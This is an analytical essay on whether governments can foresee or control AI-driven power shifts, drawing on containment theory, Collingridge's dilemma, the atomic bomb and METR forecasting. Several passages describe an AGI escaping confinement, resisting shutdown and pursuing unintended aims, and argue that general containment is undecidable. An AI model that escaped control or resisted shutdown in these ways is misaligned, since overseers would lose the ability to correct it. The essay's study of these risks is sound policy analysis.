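# Whether governments can foresee or control shifts of power caused by AI

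## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Security officials, AI companies, economists and computer scientists debate the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on political and military power. Much of the debate concerns machines that match or far exceed people at most intellectual work. Some analysts think such machines could change who holds power in the world in ways that no government can predict or control in advance.

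The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody can understand or control the shift beforehand, however hard they prepare. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge came close to saying this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which describes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He added that work toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because a ban would only guarantee that somebody else created it first.

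The weak form of the claim is that governments cannot now understand or control the shift, though they might become able to. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and found none who were confident that they could predict this future or that they knew the best course of action. One reason, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *The AI Balance of Power*, is that the leading AI companies understand the technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough may catch governments unprepared.

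If the strong form of the claim is right, a government that pays for forecasts, inspections or export controls is wasting its money, but these may be the right things to spend on if only the weak form is right.

### Power and the ways it can shift

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people, though definitions vary slightly. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre's 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the bar at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) calls the threshold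 "unknown, potentially unknowable", so there may be no clear signal when AI reaches it.

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, though the US administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI improving AI.

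Power is the ability to get one's way when others would prefer something else, and a power shift is a large change in who has that ability. AI could shift power between states. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Writers on the subject call a lead a decisive strategic advantage when it lets its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

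Power could also move between states and companies or small groups. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might concentrate power, described one route in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies. Rulers and executives have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse an order. Davidson worries that a government or company could command "legions" of AI workers built for complete obedience, and so no longer need those people. Power could move from people to AI systems, too. Mitre gives the example of an AGI that breaks out of confinement, acts across computer networks beyond anyone's control and resists attempts to turn it off.

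Experts do not agree on which of these to expect, or whether to expect any. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published opinion into three camps. One expects the first builder of superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Another expects humanity to lose control of it. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. The camps disagree about which outcomes are possible, how likely they are and how AI would lead to them. Decision theorists call this kind of disagreement deep uncertainty.

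"Unpredictable" can also mean that a government may not know when a capability will arrive, what it will be, who will gain from it, or how others will react. Forecasters can do well on one of these questions and fail at the rest. Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent of human ones. The government would then know what had arrived and when, but not whether those million programmers would help attackers more than defenders, or whether a rival state would copy the model, bargain over it or try to destroy it.

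### Can anyone predict a smarter machine?

The case for the strong form rests on a few theoretical arguments of uneven quality. Vinge argues by analogy. People can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can try them out, and that difference put human history beyond anything an animal could follow. Machines that think much faster or better than people would create a similar gap. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had already met "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. He admitted that, for the weeks after such machines appear, "I have only analogies to point to." He also thought people might have some slight control, since they start the process and set its initial conditions, though as with an avalanche it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

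Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. At most, the argument rules out predicting every decision. A person could guess a few decisions correctly, or predict their general direction, without being as smart as the machine. Yampolskiy acknowledges that his result does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance, and he thinks people can still make some predictions about the AIs they design.

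The most rigorous argument comes from computer science. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, ask whether there could be a procedure, call it Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and always answers correctly, in finite time, whether running R on D will harm humans. They show that there could not, in these steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out some harmful act.
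2. The new program harms humans if and only if T finishes.
3. So Harm, applied to the new program, would reveal whether T finishes on I.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program and every input (the "halting problem"). So Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a superintelligence as stopping the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. This requires Harm, a general procedure for deciding whether the machine will cause harm. Because no such procedure exists, no general method of containment exists either.

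Other researchers disagree about how far this reaches. Much of the dispute concerns Rice's theorem, which is related to Turing's result. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) builds on that theorem and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so deciding whether a machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned,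 but point out that engineers can assemble provably safe systems from provably safe parts. They conclude that safety should be designed in, because nobody can count on checking for it afterwards.

Even if the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues holds as stated, it supports the strong form much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guard that never errs in either direction. It does not rule out a guard that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless, because such a guard will sometimes block harmless ones. Governments would have to weigh the lost usefulness, which may be large, but the theorem does not make such a guard impossible. The proof also applies to any machine that can simulate any other program, including an ordinary laptop with enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a nuclear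 war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason for confidence. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and they may be right, but they say that computability theory cannot answer that question.

The theorem also has no bearing on whether China or the United States will be stronger in 2035, or whether a company will be able to defy its own government, because it concerns whether a program will harm people. Those are questions about aggregates, and people often forecast aggregates even when they cannot follow the parts.

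Chess is the standard illustration. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines watching Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster. A weak player in the audience cannot reliably predict Kasparov's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. But he can predict with some confidence that Kasparov will win, and a loss would be evidence against that prediction. The formula used for chess ratings also gives an expected result without using any information about the moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)), or about 0.91 points a game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

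Results from physics suggest the same conclusion. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes that nobody can predict in detail without running them step by step. Some of them become predictable when the observer tracks only large-scale behaviour. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubts Vinge's wall. Bostrom argued that if several independent superintelligent agents competed, people could still use economic reasoning to predict some of what they did.

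So worst-case impossibility does not settle whether anyone can forecast a power shift. But the chess example is limited, because the spectator knows Kasparov's goal, the rules and which player is stronger. Forecasters of a contest between states know something about the goals and rules but disagree about which side is stronger. If an AI system has escaped control, forecasters probably won't know its goals, which makes the shift from people to machines the hardest of the three shifts to forecast. Foresight is also separate from control, since the losing grandmaster may foresee the result as clearly as any spectator and still be unable to prevent it.

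### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of how foresight and control can arrive at different times. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reproduces a 1980 passage in which he observed that early in a technology's life, when society can still control it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow". Industries have grown up around the technology, and people have arranged their lives and incomes to fit it.

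Collingridge proposed remedies rather than concluding that control was hopeless. He favoured decisions that people could get wrong without serious harm, which meant keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. AI developers have mostly done the opposite, relying on enormous data centres.

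Regulators have done better since 1980 than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that the tension between knowledge and control arises nearly everywhere but seldom defeats regulators altogether. Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of an uncontrollable technology, but the article counts civilian nuclear power among the successes, because reactors are few, competent organisations run them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Regulators did worse with risks that worked through newly discovered mechanisms, risks that depended on how people and politicians responded, and technologies that were diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI fits all of those descriptions rather well. It does resemble nuclear power in one helpful way, since the largest training runs take place in a small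 number of big, expensive facilities.

What governments would have to control is itself a long list. Mitre, drawing on a February 2025 paper that he wrote with Joel Predd, set out five problems that AGI poses for national security:

- Wonder weapons: a sudden capability that gives its first owner a large advantage, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot retaliate.
- Systemic shifts: a broad change in what makes a state strong, for example in whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them. Here the state that adopts AI best may gain more than the one that invents it.
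- Empowered nonexperts: AI that acts as a "malicious mentor" and explains, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: AI with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, possibly with aims its makers never intended.
- Instability: a race for AGI that itself brings on a conflict.

Unlike the others, the last of these problems does not require AGI. A state may act merely because it believes that its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and Mitre warns that perceived capabilities could matter as much as real ones. In remarks that NSI (2025) summarised under the title of the testimony, Mitre also stressed that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse. A government that rushes to build a wonder weapon before a rival does, for example, speeds up the race and has less time to make sure that its own AI stays under control.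 In a video that accompanied the testimony, Mitre said that government is also handicapped because it is not the one developing this technology.

### A century in a decade

In his dilemma, Collingridge assumed that society would at least have years to notice a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could leave it much less time. They expect that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

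The calculation uses a standard model of economic growth, in which the growth rate of technology equals α × S^λ × A^(−β). S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4 because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Over the past century, research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year. In the model's steady state, that gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast from the outset, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40 per cent a year. After ten years, research effort is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620, times its starting level.

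Human researchers could not achieve that. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, with better training and algorithms contributing a factor of ten and additional chips a factor of 2.5. In their conservative scenario, it grows only fivefold a year once AI matches the human research workforce. That is still a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, which in their model yields more than three hundred years of progress.

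One objection is that research depends on more than thinking, including laboratory equipment and the time needed for drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their simple model overstates the speed-up for this reason. They reply that fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance fast enough to raise the average pace of progress, and that abundant AI labour would extract more information from each experiment. Some analysts also expect AI to spread slowly through armies and economies, however fast research moves.

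If the argument is even half right, institutions will have less time to make important decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The real crisis lasted thirteen days, and Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a far riskier decision. If everything sped up equally, the same history would simply happen faster, but people do not think, argue or hold elections any faster because their technology improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

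This argument strongly supports the weak form of the claim but gives little support to the strong form. The calculation is itself a forecast, and it would make no sense if Vinge's wall really hid the future. It predicts that governments will be short of time, which they can partly make up for by deciding some things early. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the production of chip components across democratic countries before any one group can monopolise them. They also warn that some options of this kind will disappear once the intelligence explosion begins.

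### Four questions

Theory, then, leaves the matter open, and the way to make headway is to look at cases. Four questions keep foresight and control apart:

1. Was the shift seen coming?
2. Were its size and its beneficiaries known?
3. Did a means of control exist?
4. Was it used in time?

The first two questions test foresight. A government can pass the first and fail the second, as when officials expect a new weapon but misjudge who will have it and how soon. The last two test control. A "no" to the third is much worse than a "no" to the fourth, because in the fourth case a usable tool existed, even though nobody used it in time.

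The same four questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow, starting with the atomic bomb. If the strong form of the claim is right, the answers should be "no" in nearly every case, for reasons that better preparation could not have removed. If only the weak form is right, the answers should be mixed, and the failures should trace back to particular gaps, such as a warning that never reached the right official or a law that came two years late. None of the cases involves a superintelligence, so even if most answers were "yes", Vinge could still be right about what comes later.

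## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

When the Second World War began in 1939, physicists in several countries knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. By 1949 the United States had built the bomb, destroyed two cities with it and lost its monopoly on it. Power shifted twice, first toward the United States and then toward the Soviet Union, and officials left good records of what they expected each time.

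### What the scientists foresaw

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, the first technical description of a workable atomic bomb. They estimated its energy at about 1,000 tons of dynamite, expected the blast to destroy life across the centre of a big city, and warned of dangerous radiation. They also anticipated nuclear deterrence, arguing that "the most effective reply" to an enemy with such a bomb would be to threaten to use another (quoted in *Seeing a Super-Bomb*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). The Hiroshima bomb, five years later, was about fifteen times as powerful as they had estimated, but they had foreseen the main kinds of damage it would do.

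According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls's warning reached a British government committee, whose report of summer 1941 strongly influenced the American programme. As refugees, the two men could not join the committee, but it took them on as consultants.

It was harder to predict how long the first owner would stay ahead. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate controls before a race began. That September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb in the "utmost secrecy". According to a history by the US Energy Department's OSTI, they rejected informing the world as a step toward international control, and Roosevelt did not show the agreement to any of his advisers. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, learned enough to worry,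 and complained in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had thought the matter "only part way through".

On 30 September 1944, Bush and James Conant warned Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) cites some historians who think Bush and Conant wrote to correct Roosevelt's belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. The two men said the United States could not monopolize the raw materials. They proposed sharing the science with all countries, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and creating an international inspection body.

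Others agreed. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told the new president, Harry Truman, that the United States almost certainly could not keep its position indefinitely. Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago warned of an arms race in the Franck Report of June 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe this and several similar warnings in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI that looks for lessons about AI in early attempts to control the bomb. They judge that the scientists, many of whom expected a Soviet bomb within a few years, were closer to the truth than the general who ran the project.

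### Estimates of the first Soviet bomb

From November 1945, General Leslie Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) came closer. In October 1946, its Office of Reports and Estimates expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the office's later estimates became more precise but less accurate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

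| Source of estimate | Date of estimate | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Within four years | About a year too early |
| Groves | From November 1945 | In twenty years | About 16 years too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Some months to four years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Up to 17 months too late |
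| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly four years too late |

Five days before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA repeated its estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. It repeated the estimate again on 20 September, three weeks after the test (Burr 2009, National Security Archive). The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was fair if Congress had planned around the earliest possible date in the estimate, but the committee's chairman replied by reading out the most probable date.

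Uranium was the largest source of error. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore that was 1 or 2 per cent uranium. An Anglo-American trust bought up foreign supplies, and in December 1945 Groves claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of world output. He treated the buying as a state secret, so few people could question the assumption behind his twenty-year estimate. Project secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who disagreed with him, from arguing their case. Carl Shulman, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, later calculated that the Soviet economy's annual output was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so Stalin could afford a bomb even in a ruined country.

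The CIA had evidence that should have changed its mind. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in extracting uranium metal from ore, and Steury says the shipments were enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts worked out that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors. But their estimate of Soviet ore, based on prewar geological surveys, was too low for a project of that size, so they concluded that the project must be going badly. By then the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals.

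The analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists would move at roughly the American pace, even though those scientists knew that a bomb could work and had information from spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Burr reckons that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, but as late as July 1950 the CIA believed that they had gained nothing from it. The agency had no comparable sources inside the Soviet programme. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* adds that the CIA tracked Soviet production of heavy water without knowing that the Soviets had chosen graphite, the other material that could be used to make plutonium. The Soviet bomb also got little attention. Of about eighty estimates that the CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with it.

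Detection went much better. In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, told the air force to build a system to detect foreign nuclear tests. Many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they opposed the effort, but an interim network was running by spring 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The network had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. This time more flights followed, and the navy checked rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Laboratories analysed the debris and concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. Truman (1949) told the public on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*.

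### Secrecy and the Baruch Plan

The American government first tried to keep others from learning how to make a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put the technology under a civilian commission and created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel. The Act allowed the death penalty for passing such data to a foreign power with intent to harm the United States. It also cut off most cooperation with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

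By the time the law passed, much of the information had already gotten out. Fuchs had passed on secrets from the wartime project. The government, with Groves's support, had also published the Smyth Report in August 1945, a semi-technical account of how the United States made the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

The more ambitious attempt at control began in the State Department. Consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its facilities among several countries so that no single state would end up with all of them if the agreement collapsed. An article by Los Alamos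 National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules, rather than immediate punishment.

Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch toughened the report and, on 14 June 1946, introduced the result as a choice "between the quick and the dead", words that Williams (2005) quotes at the start of an essay on the plan. It had four main parts:

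1. Ownership: the international authority would own or manage every activity "potentially dangerous to world security". Baruch left mining and refining to private companies.
2. Inspection: the authority would license and inspect everything else. A survey of Soviet resources would come first.
3. Sanctions: violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to prevent it.
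4. Disarmament: the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, once the controls were in place.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Americans would never have accepted these terms. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

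### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan faced so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have saved it. The order of its steps was one of the worst. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs and could still withdraw.

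Better drafting could not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspections open enough to assure Washington that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would also have shown foreigners where Soviet facilities were, and so which targets to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

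The two governments did not want an agreement badly enough to run that risk. Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials thought they could stay ahead for years, partly because of estimates like Groves's, so they saw little reason to make concessions. Baruch also spent much of his effort fighting the Security Council veto, which hardly mattered because the other powers could declare war on a great power that broke the treaty, whatever the Council decided.

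*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Countries were reluctant, but the Soviet Union would also have had to trust its security to a rival that still had the only bombs, which a reasonable government might have refused to do.

Another possible means of control was a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a longtime pacifist, called for threatening war. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, knew little about where to aim them, and expected a wider war in which the Soviet army would overrun Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that those who favoured an attack may also have been restrained by overconfidence about how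 long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. A more accurate forecast would have made the case for attacking look stronger and might have led to war.

### Answers to the four questions

The shift was foreseen. Frisch and Peierls described the weapon in 1940, and a year before the first atomic bomb was dropped, Bush and Conant warned that the monopoly would be short.

Governments only partly foresaw how large the shift of power would be and who would gain from it. Everyone expected the Soviet Union to be the main rival, but the most influential forecasts of when it would have a bomb were years too late. Officials also disagreed about how much power the bomb would give its owner. Stimson called it a "master card" in dealing with Moscow, while James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, found by late 1945 that it was not helping in negotiations. Most of the government did not know how many bombs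 the United States had. In January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan that needed 196, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

The means to control the bomb also existed only in part. Governments could own, inspect or bomb uranium mines and large factories, but they had no arrangement that both the United States and the Soviet Union would accept. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have produced one. They think it would have taken a change as drastic as Stalin dying in 1945 or the balance of forces being more equal.

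Governments did not act in time. Roosevelt and Churchill dismissed Bohr's appeal for international control in 1944, and Baruch presented his plan ten months after Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes it as a much weaker body.

On foresight, this record favours the weak form of the claim. The worst forecasts had ordinary causes, such as a general whose figures few people could check and a report about calcium that analysts explained away. Control is a harder case, because better-informed negotiators would still have faced the problem of inspection, so preparation might not have been enough. But people at the time understood that problem well. It came from the rivalry between two states and had little to do with a failure to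 predict what a bomb would do. This is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Inspection poses the same problem for AI as it did for the bomb. An inspector who could confirm that a data centre was not training a forbidden model would probably also see military or commercial secrets, and anyone drafting a treaty on superintelligence will have to deal with that. Relying on whoever holds the most secrets is also a danger in both cases, since Groves made a worse forecast than his critics despite having better access to information than almost any of them.

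Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A Soviet test left radioactive dust that a plane could collect over the Pacific, but AI has been improving gradually and may reach AGI without any such signal. Hiroshima showed what the danger looked like, which is one reason governments took such radical proposals seriously in 1946. The risk of losing control of an AI system is more theoretical, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it can sound far-fetched.

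Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviets had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took them until 1949. Someone who steals a trained AI model's files needs only enough computing power to run the model. Training a leading model from scratch still takes large numbers of advanced chips, so chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI.

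The American government owned its bombs and most of the plants that made them, so it could at least offer to hand them over. Private companies, by contrast, build most advanced AI, so a government would need their cooperation, or power over them, before it could promise much to another state. AI also has many more commercial uses than nuclear technology had in the 1940s, which makes tight restrictions more expensive.

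Perhaps the most important difference is that the Soviet Union could come second and still make itself safe, while a state that falls behind in AI may not be able to count on that. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, more of them add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful, and some analysts ask whether it could undo nuclear deterrence itself. A state without that assurance of safety would have more reason to cheat on an agreement or to attack early.

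## Forecasts of AI capability and how they have scored

Groves and the CIA had to guess at a programme hidden inside another country. AI forecasters have an easier task in one respect, because companies sell access to very capable models that anyone can test. But few forecasters check their predictions against what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* noted that papers routinely call AI progress fast but seldom say exactly how fast, or whether people expected it.

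A government that hopes to prepare for a power shift first needs to know when an AI capability will arrive. Forecasters mainly estimate this by extending a trend line, pooling the judgement of many people, or writing a detailed scenario, and each method now has a track record.

### Extending a trend line

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The method has four steps:

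1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that a program can score. They range from jobs of a few seconds to jobs of many hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. The average time of those who succeed counts as the task's length, and METR estimates the length where nobody succeeds.
3. Each AI model attempts the same tasks.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

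METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Fitting the curve to those two points gives a k of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 26 per cent of the time. Because success falls gradually as tasks get longer, a model will fail some tasks much shorter than its time horizon and complete some much longer ones.

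In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about one hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) twenty months later, in November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours, nearly four times as long, and now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

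The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks in between. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revised long-run doubling time was 196 days, almost the same as before. The November update then added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

Kinniment and her colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once models complete nearly every task in a set, only a few hard tasks distinguish them, and small choices in the analysis affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less.

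On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the version released ten weeks earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If METR's November estimate of 27 hours is about right, so was her January forecast, and she gave up on it too soon.

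METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean 12 to 62. It remains unchecked whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too.

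Equal steps on METR's chart also don't mean equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that AI models have almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

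A bigger worry is that METR's trend may hold only for work that a computer can check. AI developers train their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and is easiest to use where a program can recognise them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. METR has begun to test models on work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the best went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal (2026),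 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, points out that METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend yet.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks there is an enormous gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data published by OpenAI and Google on AI doing work inside the companies. He estimated that the time horizon at 80 per cent success was about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. Estimates that extend METR's trend to the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

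One reply is that employees sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete, which makes an 80 per cent success rate very hard to reach. This could explain some of the gap. If one task in ten were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 89 per cent of the others, which would cut its measured horizon by a little more than half on a curve shaped like GPT-5's. Nearly one task in five would have to be impossible to explain a 33-fold gap. That seems high, so Naam is probably right that much of the gap is real.

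### Asking experts and forecasters

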